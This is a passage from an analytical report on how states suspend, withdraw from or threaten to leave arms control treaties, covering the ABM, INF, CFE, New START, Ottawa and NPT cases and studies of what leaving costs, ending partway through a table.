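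Soviet officials said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, gives the real reason in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), drawing on a book by two former Soviet officials. The military wanted early warning of missiles from the north-east, and building at Krasnoyarsk was cheaper than at a permitted site such as Norilsk, which had brutal weather and no infrastructure for construction.

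By July 1988 President Reagan's advisers were debating whether to declare the radar a material breach. Most thought it was one. Supporters of a declaration argued that if the United States would not act on such a clear case, future governments would be unlikely to act on less clear ones. Opponents pointed out that a declaration would mainly give the United States a legal right to suspend the treaty, and no agency wanted to suspend any part of it. The U.S. State Department volume shows that they feared a declaration without any action would look weak, and that Congress might respond by passing laws to keep the country in the treaty.

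At a formal review of the treaty that August, the United States did not declare a material breach but kept the option open. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), it said it would "have to consider" such a declaration and that nothing in the review reduced its rights. Reserving those rights was a sensible precaution, because under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention a state can lose the right to act on a breach if it appears to accept the situation. The United States also refused to conclude any new agreement on strategic weapons or missile defence until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar.

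The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1987 and offered in July 1988 to dismantle it, with conditions. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* linked the offer to reports that Reagan's advisers had recommended declaring a material breach. As a last resort, Soviet officials also considered offering to dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries agreed not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years.

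In September 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev promised President George H. W. Bush that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. The next month Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation of ABM", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The newspaper's *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990) reported that demolition began in spring 1990.

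The United States got the Soviet Union to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, which violated the ABM Treaty, without suspending the treaty or leaving it, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Gorbachev wanted a treaty on strategic weapons, and the radar was an obstacle to one. The radar was 30 storeys high, so satellites could easily observe its dismantling. It was also unfinished, so the Soviet military lost little by giving it up. Even so, the process took about seven years. The United States could wait that long because it did not yet want to do anything that the treaty forbade.

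### The INF Treaty from accusation to exit

The United States began the INF dispute in much the same way, publicly accusing Russia in July 2014 of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia called the accusation "unfounded" and replied that American armed drones met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Shrugs Off U.S. Accusations of Nuclear Treaty Violation* (2014).

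Russia also complained that the United States was testing its missile defences against target missiles that resembled banned ones, and that it planned to install Mk-41 launchers in Romania and Poland. Ships use this launcher to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, which the treaty would have banned on land. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States answered that the Mk-41 had never launched a ground-based cruise missile and that the land version was different from the one on ships.

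According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump to Withdraw the United States* (2019), nearly six years of diplomacy and more than 30 meetings had failed to bring Russia back into compliance. A mobile missile is harder to monitor than a giant radar, and Russia seems to have valued the missile much more. Krepon suspects the Russian military had wanted such missiles back since Gorbachev gave them up, though he calls this speculative.

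On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and began withdrawing from it, on separate legal grounds. *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) reports that the State Department justified the suspension under customary law, citing Russia's material breach, and the withdrawal under the supreme-interests clause in Article XV. The suspension took effect immediately, while the withdrawal would take six months.

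Russia insisted that the 9M729 had a range of less than 500 kilometres. If that was true, the United States had no right to suspend the treaty over the missile, but its withdrawal would still have been valid, provided that it sincerely believed its supreme interests were in danger. Article 60 also lets a state terminate a two-party treaty for material breach, but that would have required the United States to be right about the missile. It would also have raised the question of whether the INF Treaty still had only two parties, since other former Soviet republics had inherited it.

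The evidence still mattered politically. European allies were reportedly dismayed when President Trump announced the plan to leave in October 2018. By February 2019, after months of consultation, NATO's secretary general said all allies fully supported the decision.

In its notice of withdrawal, the United States said the treaty would end unless Russia eliminated every 9M729 missile, with its launchers and equipment, within six months. Russia refused in March, saying the United States had declared the missiles in violation "without any reason", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Destroy Missiles U.S. Claims Break INF Treaty* (2019). The withdrawal took effect on 2 August.

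### Russia's suspensions of the CFE Treaty and New START

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. In July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the treaty and did so on 12 December, complaining that NATO members had not ratified a 1999 revision. Those members were waiting for Russia to remove its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised.

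The CFE Treaty let members withdraw on 150 days' notice but had no clause on suspension. When Russia suspended the treaty, it gave the same 150 days' notice. Kolb describes an argument for this approach, that a state with the right to leave a treaty may also take the lesser step of suspending it if it meets the conditions for leaving. NATO governments did not accept that Russia had a right to suspend the treaty.

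When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty, it stopped sharing data and admitting inspectors but remained a party for almost 16 years. In 2011 the United States and its allies stopped giving Russia the data that the treaty required. Russia withdrew in November 2023, and NATO members responded by suspending the treaty. A state that suspends a treaty can legally resume it at any time, but Russia's case shows that it may never do so.

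The New START dispute began over inspections, which the United States and Russia had paused in March 2020 because of the pandemic. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) reports that when the United States asked to inspect a site in August 2022, Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that American travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out. In November Russia called off a meeting of the commission that handled disputes under the treaty. In January 2023 the United States found Russia noncompliant on both counts.

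Putin announced the suspension a few weeks later. Russia's foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach, including violations of the limits on weapons. It also claimed a *fundamental change of circumstances*, saying that the United States was seeking to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia. Under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, a state can use this argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the duties they still have to perform. Russia's argument was weak on the last condition, because American hostility did not make it harder to stay below 1,550 warheads, and Russia promised to keep doing so.

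Russia could have avoided the legal argument by withdrawing on three months' notice, but Putin stressed that it was not withdrawing. Withdrawal would also have ended the limits on American forces. The suspension let Russia keep inspectors out while the United States, which considered the treaty still in force, continued to observe the limits.

The United States responded with *countermeasures* rather than suspending the treaty in return. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, but a state may take them to induce another state to stop violating its obligations, provided they are proportionate and reversible. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. In March 2023 the United States withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, though it published the overall totals in May. In June it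 stopped sending updates on the location and status of its missiles, revoked Russian inspectors' visas, and said it would not share flight data from missile tests. The treaty did not require it to share the flight data unilaterally.

Countermeasures require an earlier breach, as suspension does, but they leave the treaty fully in force. They were weak in this case because they deprived Russia of information and visits that it had already shown it could do without, and Russia did not resume inspections.

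The two countries had carried out 328 inspections under the treaty, and without more of them the United States lost a good deal of knowledge about Russia's arsenal. In September 2022 Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit throughout 2022, but thought Russia was probably below it at the end of the year. Deep Cuts' *New START's Uncertain Future* predicted that confidence would keep falling. It also noted that a return to full implementation would let Russia pursue its complaints about how the United States had converted weapons so that they no longer counted.

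Suspending New START did not delay its expiry. The treaty allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two countries had used in 2021. Hours after it expired in February 2026, Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep the limits for another year. DW (2026) reported that he called the treaty "badly negotiated", said it was "being grossly violated" and asked for a new one.

### Ukraine and the landmine convention

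Ukraine turned to suspension because of the Ottawa convention's ban on leaving during a war. Ukraine's president signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025. The foreign ministry argued that Russia, which never joined the convention, had gained an advantage by using mines on a massive scale, and that nobody could have foreseen this when Ukraine joined. It also said the ban restricted Ukraine's right to self-defence, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025).

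In July Ukraine told the United Nations that it had decided to suspend the Ottawa Convention from the 17th. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic and Human Rights Watch, reproduces the one-sentence notice, which cited the Vienna Convention without naming an article. Human Rights Watch notes that a draft Ukrainian law would continue the suspension until the end of the war. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) identifies Ukraine as the first state to refuse its duties under the convention during a war.

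Kolb examines the possible grounds for suspension. Russia never joined the treaty, so it cannot have breached it. Even if Russia had joined, Article 60 does not allow suspension of provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, and the mine ban is probably one of these. Performance is not impossible either, because Ukraine can comply with the ban, although doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

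The remaining ground is a fundamental change of circumstances, which no international tribunal has accepted since the Vienna Convention entered into force. Ukraine could argue that it never expected to face an invader that was free to use mines. But members promise "never under any circumstances" to use mines, which armies use mainly in war. Kolb leaves the question open but concludes that, either way, Ukraine could not suspend the convention immediately and on its own, because the law of treaties requires it to involve the other parties.

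Ukraine also gains little from the argument that a state with the right to leave a treaty may suspend it. The suspension would have to meet the conditions for withdrawal, so it could not begin until the war ended, which is when Ukraine plans to lift it.

According to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*, the states that formally objected to Ukraine's suspension of the convention included Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting concluded that the convention does not permit suspension and called on Ukraine to keep taking part "as a State Party". Five of Russia's other neighbours could withdraw in the ordinary way because they were at peace.

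The Ottawa members answered the legal question, which the NPT's members never did for North Korea, but they could not make Ukraine comply. The wartime restriction kept Ukraine formally in the treaty but did not stop it from declaring that it would no longer observe the ban. Kolb also wonders whether such strict rules will discourage other states from joining.

### What an injured state gives up by leaving

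Withdrawal appeals to an injured state because it does not require winning an argument about the facts, but the state gives up much of its legal position against the violator. The Krasnoyarsk radar remained a violation while it stood, so the United States could raise it at every meeting and make new agreements depend on its removal. After the US withdrawal from the INF Treaty took effect on 2 August 2019, the United States could still complain that Russia had broken the treaty, but it could no longer say that keeping the 9M729 was illegal.

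After the American withdrawal, Russia said it would not deploy such missiles for the time being, although the United States maintained that Russia already had. Russia ended this moratorium in August 2025, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia lifts moratorium on deployment of intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reported. By then the United States had its own ground-based launcher, the Typhon, which can fire Tomahawks, and Germany wanted to buy Typhon launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. Both Russia and the United States could now openly field weapons that the treaty had banned.

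The effect of withdrawal on inspections depends on whether any are still taking place. On-site inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, so the United States lost none by withdrawing. Under New START, Russia had already stopped admitting U.S. inspectors. If the United States had withdrawn in 2023, it would have lost its legal claim to resume inspections, along with Russia's promise to observe the treaty's limits.

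Leaving therefore hurts a state least when it wants the forbidden weapon itself. In 1988 no American agency wanted to do anything the ABM Treaty prohibited, and the government waited. In 2019 the Pentagon wanted missiles that the INF Treaty banned, partly because China had them. Had the United States stayed in the treaty, it could have deployed them only by relying on the disputed suspension.

Returning to a treaty is also harder after leaving it than after suspending it. During a suspension, the Vienna Convention requires the parties to avoid anything that would obstruct the treaty's return to operation. Once a two-party treaty has ended, there is nothing to rejoin, so the United States would need a new treaty and 67 Senate votes to approve it. Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, complained in February 2019 that the United States and Russia had cancelled a treaty essentially designed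 for Europe, "and we are left sitting there".

Nothing has replaced the INF Treaty or New START. In November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

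## Threatening to withdraw as a way to resist pressure

A government that threatens to leave a treaty keeps the benefits of membership while it waits to see what the others will offer. North Korea's 1993 notice of withdrawal led to the Agreed Framework, so such threats can win concessions. Iran has repeatedly threatened to leave since 2018, as inspectors, European governments and the United States pressed it over its nuclear programme, but it has never given notice.

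### How an exit threat works

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that people who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a state can leave it ("exit") or stay and complain ("voice"). Helfer applies this to treaties and observes that states often use exit, or the threat of it, to give their complaints more weight. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, in the 1970s and 1980s. It withdrew its funding and returned after they had addressed its complaints. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out of three UN agencies in the 1950s and later rejoined.

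A threat like this works if the other members believe it and value the state's membership, and if the state would rather have a deal than leave. In the earlier model, setting cheating aside, complying is worth 3 to the state and leaving is worth B − R, or 8 when the penalty R is 2. The state will then stay only for a concession worth at least 5 to it. The others will grant one only if they value the state's membership more than what they would give up. If R rises to 8, leaving is worth only 2, and the state would stay without a concession.

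In that case the threat is a bluff, but it can succeed because the other members have to guess at B and R. The bluff gets harder to repeat, since each threat a government makes and drops gives the others a better idea of how much it thinks it would lose by leaving.

Governments do not carry out about 90 percent of their threats to leave international organizations, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026), which counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three or four a year. The 90 percent figure is weak evidence of how often threats succeed, because it includes both governments that stayed after winning a concession and governments that were bluffing.

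Some threats to withdraw have clearly worked. In 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which governs mail between countries. The United States won lower costs and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Other NATO members also sped up planned increases in defence spending after Trump threatened to leave the alliance. In both cases, the other members could hardly replace the United States.

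von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that countries are no more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement. That counts against any general claim that states leave to escape punishment, although the study covers organizations of every kind, and a pattern specific to weapons could easily disappear in the average.

### Evidence from 473 investment treaties

The most direct statistical test of whether exit gives a state leverage concerns investment treaties. Wu (2024), in *Strategized Exit*, examined 473 of them, involving 112 countries over 50 years. In 160 cases, one party had ended the treaty without the other's consent. Most investment treaties have a *sunset clause*, which continues to protect existing investors for 5 to 20 years after one party ends the treaty in this way. The clause does not apply if the two governments end or replace the treaty together.

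A government that wants to be free of its obligations should therefore avoid triggering a long sunset clause, but Wu argues that some governments trigger one deliberately. Existing investors keep their protection, so the country doesn't scare them off. New investors from the partner country get none, which gives the partner a reason to negotiate a new treaty on better terms. Indonesia ended its treaty with Singapore in 2016, which started a ten-year sunset period, and the two countries signed a new treaty in 2018.

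The study treats the country with the smaller economy as the host of the investment and finds that treaties with longer sunset clauses are more likely to be ended by one side. In the simplest model, each additional year in the clause is associated with about 9 percent higher odds of such an ending. The result also holds without India, which ended far more treaties than any other country.

This is suggestive, but the study did not measure what governments got after leaving, so it does not show that leaving won anyone better terms. The regressions use only 189 to 212 observations. Wu reports that the effect is strongest in countries with declining growth, but the relevant term is not statistically significant in any of the models. The theory also leaves unclear why a longer clause should put more pressure on the partner, since new investors remain unprotected until the two countries sign another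 treaty, however long the old clause lasts. Perhaps long clauses make leaving safer for the host, or appear in the lopsided treaties that hosts most want to escape.

Only part of this applies to security treaties. There too, a state can use formal exit as a negotiating move, and a clause meant to keep it in the treaty may not deter it from leaving. But the mechanism is mostly different. The arms control treaties compared earlier have no sunset clauses, and the NPT has about 190 parties, whereas the two parties to an investment treaty can settle privately. An investment treaty partner worries about its firms' future profits when the other country leaves, but the neighbours of a country that leaves the NPT worry about a bomb and may attack instead of negotiating.

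### Iran's warnings up to the return of UN sanctions

Iran ratified the NPT in 1970. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared nuclear activities, and the Council imposed a series of sanctions. A 2015 deal with six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, suspended those sanctions in return for limits on Iran's programme. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions.

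Within weeks, Iranian officials began to mention leaving the NPT. According to Evans, they repeated the warning through 2019. In January 2020, after a US air strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, they specified that Iran would leave if the remaining parties to the 2015 deal took its case to the Security Council.

Some evidence suggests that Iran's leadership had seriously discussed leaving the treaty. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, published by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, quotes a new book by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian ambassador. In it, Mousavian recounts an April 2019 conversation in which Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, said he had proposed suspending Iran's NPT commitments while opening direct talks with Trump. AGSI thinks the interest in leaving may therefore be more than a tactic. But Zarif's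 proposal paired the suspension with negotiations, as someone using withdrawal as a threat would. The account is also third-hand and became public seven years after the conversation.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*). Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States later struck nuclear sites too. On 16 June Iran's foreign ministry said parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT.

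In July, President Masoud Pezeshkian instead signed a law suspending inspectors' access until Iran had guarantees for the security of its nuclear facilities, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). By the IAEA's figures, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. After the strikes, inspectors could not verify where much of it was.

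UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, after Iran and the United States had failed to agree on restoring the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran had said in 2020 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty over a very similar event, but it stayed in the treaty.

### The war of 2026 and the urgent bill

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. On 28 March a member of parliament, Malek Shariati, introduced a bill called "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation". *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Flatoff, 2026) describes its three main parts: leaving the treaty, repealing the law that implemented the 2015 deal, and supporting new agreements on peaceful nuclear technology with partner countries. The bill was to go through with "triple urgency", parliament's fastest procedure, but parliament had not met in person since the strikes began, and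 nobody knew when it would.

Meanwhile, Iran submitted five working papers to the NPT review conference that opened in New York in April, which suggests it was not about to leave the treaty.

Members of Iran's parliament revived the idea in August. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, called withdrawal the "best response" to growing US economic pressure. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the country's Supreme National Security Council, said NPT membership did nothing to prevent an American attack.

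On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran had refused access to the bombed sites and had not provided updated reports on its nuclear material. Iran's ambassador to the agency answered that safe access was "materially impossible" because of the strikes.

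Eleven days later another member, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted a new triple-urgency proposal. According to Зеркало.az's *В парламенте Ирана подготовили законопроект о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026), deputy speaker Ali Nikzad said at the end of September that parliament was studying the international consequences of a withdrawal bill but would vote on it the day it reached the floor. By mid-November the calls had spread to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader. Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) quotes another senior member of parliament in its title.

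On 23 November the chair of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that the bills were ready and that members had the will to pass them. The foreign ministry's spokesman said that the treaty applied to Iran as long as Iran belonged to it. Both statements are in NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). By early December Iran had still not announced a withdrawal.

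### Who in Iran can decide

Most of the threats to withdraw come from parliament, but it does not have the final say. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and lawyers that reviews legislation, can veto any bill. Azizi said the decision belonged to the state's leadership and that parliament would supply "legal cover" once the leadership had decided, as quoted in *Fars* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Парламентская газета.

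In September the leadership seems to have opposed withdrawal. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on Azizi's committee, said that instructions from higher officials ruled it out. According to فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), an Egyptian news report, he warned that merely debating withdrawal in parliament could do the country some harm. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon.

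This division of labour suits a government that wants to threaten withdrawal without committing itself. Members of parliament can raise the alarm while the foreign ministry reassures other governments, and the leadership can wait to see who reacts. It also makes the threat less believable than North Korea's formal notice of 1993. Iran has had bills before parliament for much of 2026, some of them supposedly urgent, but the notice period for withdrawal has not begun.

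### Why the threat may be worth more than leaving

Several analysts who spoke to DW think Iran gains more by talking about withdrawal than it would by withdrawing. Behrooz Bayat, a former IAEA consultant, expects other governments to read an actual withdrawal as a sign that Iran wants a bomb, or at least the option of one. That would bring more sanctions and perhaps another attack. Rahman Ghahremanpour, an analyst in Tehran, thinks the talk is mainly meant to get concessions from Washington and especially from European governments.

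The notice period makes the danger worse for Iran. North Korea's three-month deadline helped push the United States into talks, but Israel and the United States have already bombed Iran twice and could use three months' notice to prepare a third attack. Iran could give less notice to shorten its exposure, but that would repeat North Korea's disputed procedure.

By withdrawing, Iran would also risk losing its remaining support in the Security Council. Russia and China, together with Niger, voted against the September resolution, and they joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis". They argue that a technical matter is being politicized against a treaty member, which would be much harder to argue on behalf of a country that had left. China protected North Korea from Council action in 2003 but did not veto sanctions after its 2006 nuclear test. Russia also helps run Iran's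 civilian nuclear programme, particularly the power reactor at Bushehr, and Bayat expects withdrawal to make such cooperation more difficult legally and politically.

Iran would also lose its means of reassuring others. It has occasionally let inspectors visit undamaged sites such as Bushehr. If it ever wants to prove that the missing uranium has not gone into weapons, other governments will probably accept only the inspectors' word. A country outside the NPT could still invite inspectors in, but it would need a new agreement first.

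Iran would gain only modestly from leaving the NPT for now. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst in Rome, argues that Iran can already limit inspections and leave others uncertain about its plans while staying in the treaty, whereas leaving would turn a dispute about compliance into a declaration of intent. The treaty's central ban is also narrower than it looks. It forbids Iran to "manufacture" nuclear weapons, and Evans finds wide though not universal support for reading this as the physical construction of a weapon or, at most, its key components. During the negotiations, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to ban preparations to manufacture as well. On that reading, a stock of highly enriched uranium does not by itself break the ban, although hiding it from inspectors breaks the safeguards agreement. Iran would therefore not need to leave until shortly before building a weapon.

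In the model's terms, R is probably very high for Iran and B − R is low, so its threat to withdraw would currently be a bluff. This is a guess about what Iran's leaders believe, and another war could change how much they value a bomb.

### Iran's legal grounds and the reply to them

If Iran withdrew, its stated reasons would be among the strongest any state has given under a supreme-interests clause. Foreign armed forces bombed its nuclear facilities while it was a member of the treaty. The attacks plainly concern nuclear matters and came long after Iran joined, so the objection that Bedjaoui raised against North Korea would not apply. They also affected activities that Iran regards as its right under Article IV of the NPT, which protects the peaceful use of nuclear energy. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, presents the attacks as a failure of the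 safeguards system itself, since Iran had accepted inspectors and was bombed anyway.

Evans had already argued in 2021 that Iran had more defensible grounds for withdrawal than North Korea or the United States had for theirs. At that point Iran could cite only the renewed American sanctions, the killing of Soleimani and other hostilities, which are far less related to the treaty's subject than attacks on nuclear sites.

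Some reasons given in Tehran are weaker. American economic pressure, which Ebrahim Rezaei cited in August, has a weaker link to the treaty unless Iran ties it to the nuclear dispute. The complaint that membership failed to prevent an attack is understandable but legally irrelevant, since the NPT does not promise to protect its members from attack. Following Ardestani's advice to leave after acquiring a weapon would be disastrous for Iran's legal position, because acquiring it as a member would violate the treaty and Iran would then be leaving to escape the consequences.

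Helfer notes that even good grounds for leaving would not excuse earlier violations. The strikes may explain why inspectors cannot safely enter a bombed facility, but not the undeclared activities that the board referred to the Security Council in 2006, or whatever led to the finding of 12 June 2025, a day before the bombing began. Other governments could accept that Iran was entitled to leave and still demand an account of its uranium, but they would have to do so through the Council, where Russia and China can block the demand.

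### Whether the threats have softened enforcement

The argument that Iran's threats have worked rests mostly on timing, in that governments twice held back while Iran was talking about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran warned in January 2020 that it would leave if its case went to the Security Council, and UN sanctions did not return for more than five years. In June 2026 the IAEA's board demanded access to Iran's sites but stopped short of a referral, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

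The governments had reasons to hold back other than Iran's threat to leave the NPT. The European parties to the 2015 nuclear deal wanted to save it, and referring Iran to the UN Security Council would have ended it. In June 2026 the IAEA board may have wanted to give diplomacy more time. Without records of what these governments said to each other, the effect of the threat can only be inferred. The 2026 delay also lasted only three months.

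The failures are easier to document. After Iran threatened to leave, the UN sanctions came back, the United States and Israel attacked twice, and the board made its referral in September by a large majority. The Security Council is unlikely to act on the referral, but the Russian and Chinese vetoes are enough to explain that. The threats may even have hardened attitudes, since a government that keeps discussing withdrawal gives its enemies an argument that it wants a bomb.

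Iran seems to have more leverage from the inspections it has stopped than from its threat to withdraw. After the September vote, its officials offered to resume inspections as part of a wider agreement, and Pezeshkian told Fox News that Iran was "willing to submit ourselves to verification" on that condition. The other governments badly want to know where the uranium is. But keeping inspectors out has also weakened Iran's threat to withdraw, because those governments have already lost much of what they would lose if it left.

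## What states have paid for leaving security treaties

Iran's leaders seem to think that leaving the NPT would do them more harm than good. Most states that have left security treaties faced few consequences at the time. The most serious consequences came later, usually in response to something else the state did. Statistical studies of withdrawal from treaties of all kinds find a modest loss of cooperation that lasts for years, but they include very few security treaties.

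### Fewer agreements with former partners

Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses United Nations records from 1945 to 2010 covering 2,579 treaties with three or more parties. States ratified these treaties 74,255 times and withdrew from them 1,430 times. Many withdrawals were coordinated, for example when members replaced an old treaty with a new one. Excluding those left 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left while others remained bound. Because one exit can prompt others, the main analysis uses only the 222 that came first in their treaties.

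Schmidt measured cooperation by counting how many treaties a state ratified each year that the departing state already belonged to. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties that the United States had already ratified, so Canada's score towards the United States that year was four. The study then compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar states outside it:

**effect = change in members' score − change in non-members' score**

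In an invented example from the study, the members' average falls by 1 after a withdrawal, from 1.5 treaties to 0.5, while the non-members' average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect of the withdrawal is the members' additional drop, or −0.5.

To make the comparison fair, Schmidt matched each member with up to five non-members that had cooperated with the departing state to a similar degree over the previous four years. The matching also accounted for trade, military and economic power, and democracy.

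In the seven years after a withdrawal, members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the departing state than the matched non-members did. The gap was 5.3 percent after one year and 9.8 percent after four. Schmidt calculates that the members of an average treaty, about 25 states, would normally ratify 368 treaties with the departing state over seven years, but only about 339 after a withdrawal.

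Non-members did not change their behaviour after a withdrawal. Withdrawals are public, so if leaving a treaty gave a state a general reputation for unreliability, non-members should have become more cautious too. Schmidt attributes the remaining members' greater caution to their direct experience of being left.

The effect was larger when a major power left, when the treaty had at least 20 members, and when the treaty was the charter of an international organization. Withdrawals from economic, security, environmental, and human rights treaties all reduced later agreements on the same subject. Economic and security withdrawals reduced agreements on other subjects much more than environmental and human rights withdrawals did. Schmidt attributes this difference to the more direct losses that economic and security withdrawals cause the remaining members.

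Only nine of the 222 withdrawals were from security treaties, against 121 from economic ones, so the finding about "economic and security" treaties is mostly about economic treaties. The study also leaves out treaties between two states, such as the ABM and INF treaties, withdrawals after 2010, and governments that stop complying without formally leaving.

It is also hard to be sure that withdrawal caused the drop, because a quarrel could lead a state to leave a treaty and its former partners to avoid new agreements with it. To test for this, Schmidt treated each withdrawal as if it had happened two years earlier and checked whether cooperation fell before the real date. It did not in the main analysis, so a slow decline in relations is an unlikely explanation. The test would miss a quarrel that broke out in the same year as the withdrawal, and members may have cared about the treaty in ways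 the matching could not capture.

The measure is rather indirect, because a country that ratifies a convention with 150 members does little for any one of them. The 7.9 percent figure is good evidence that something changes between former partners, but it is little help in estimating how much a government would suffer for leaving an arms control treaty.

Because there were so few security withdrawals, Schmidt also studied one in detail. In 1966 France left a NATO agreement on the status of allied forces and told American troops to leave the country. President Lyndon Johnson ordered US officials to avoid reprisals, but Dean Rusk asked the French president, Charles de Gaulle, whether France's order to leave included the Americans buried in military cemeteries. Senior US and West German officials pushed for tougher terms in the talks that followed. NATO members made fewer agreements with France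 from 1966, but the number had returned to its earlier level by 1972. The Soviet ambassador, by contrast, said his country would be happy to sign an alliance with France.

### Leaving organizations, and what voters think of it

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, find that countries that leave international organizations tend to get worse political-risk ratings. They are also less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council, and other states are less likely to sign treaties with them. But von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find only limited material losses after withdrawals from economic organizations, as they expected, partly because states choose which organizations to leave and can often find substitutes.

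Withdrawals from international organizations are an imperfect guide to withdrawals from arms control treaties. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count only bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes the INF and Open Skies treaties. Organizations also usually survive a withdrawal. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organizations and found that withdrawals did not generally make collapse more likely, although the departure of a founding member did. States can therefore rejoin, and the two researchers report that about half of those that leave do so. A two-party arms control treaty ends when one side leaves. The main loss also differs, since a state that leaves an organization gives up a seat and some influence, while one that leaves a weapons treaty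 may lose the limits on its rival's weapons.

A government that leaves a treaty might also lose support at home, but American surveys suggest that this depends on who its supporters are. *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reports that 65 percent of respondents preferred to stay even in an imperfect organization. When people chose between invented presidential candidates, Republicans were about 5 points more likely to pick one who favoured withdrawal, while Democrats were 6 to 10 points less likely. In a separate experiment, support for leaving an organization rose from 12 to 25 percent when the question included a national-interest reason, such as security or cost.

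Arms control treaties divide American voters by party. Riehl's *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments* reports a July 2020 survey of 1,026 people, in which 67.7 percent of Republicans supported leaving Open Skies and 74.5 percent of Democrats opposed it. The respondents came from an online labour market, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the split was almost identical for the INF Treaty.

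Announcing a withdrawal can also make a treaty less popular. Republican support for the Paris Agreement fell by 9.3 points after President Trump announced in January 2025 that the United States would leave it again, according to Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). A president whose own voters approve of a withdrawal, or come to approve of it, loses little support at home.

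### The costs case by case

The table separates what a state lost when it left from what it lost afterwards.

| Withdrawal | Cost at exit | Cost later | Cause of the later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ABM Treaty, 2002 | Russia abandoned START II, which had never taken effect | Russia had a stronger argument for new weapons | Fear of future US missile defences |
| North Korea, NPT, 2003 | Two unfinished power reactors | UN sanctions from 2006, severe from 2016 | Nuclear and missile tests |
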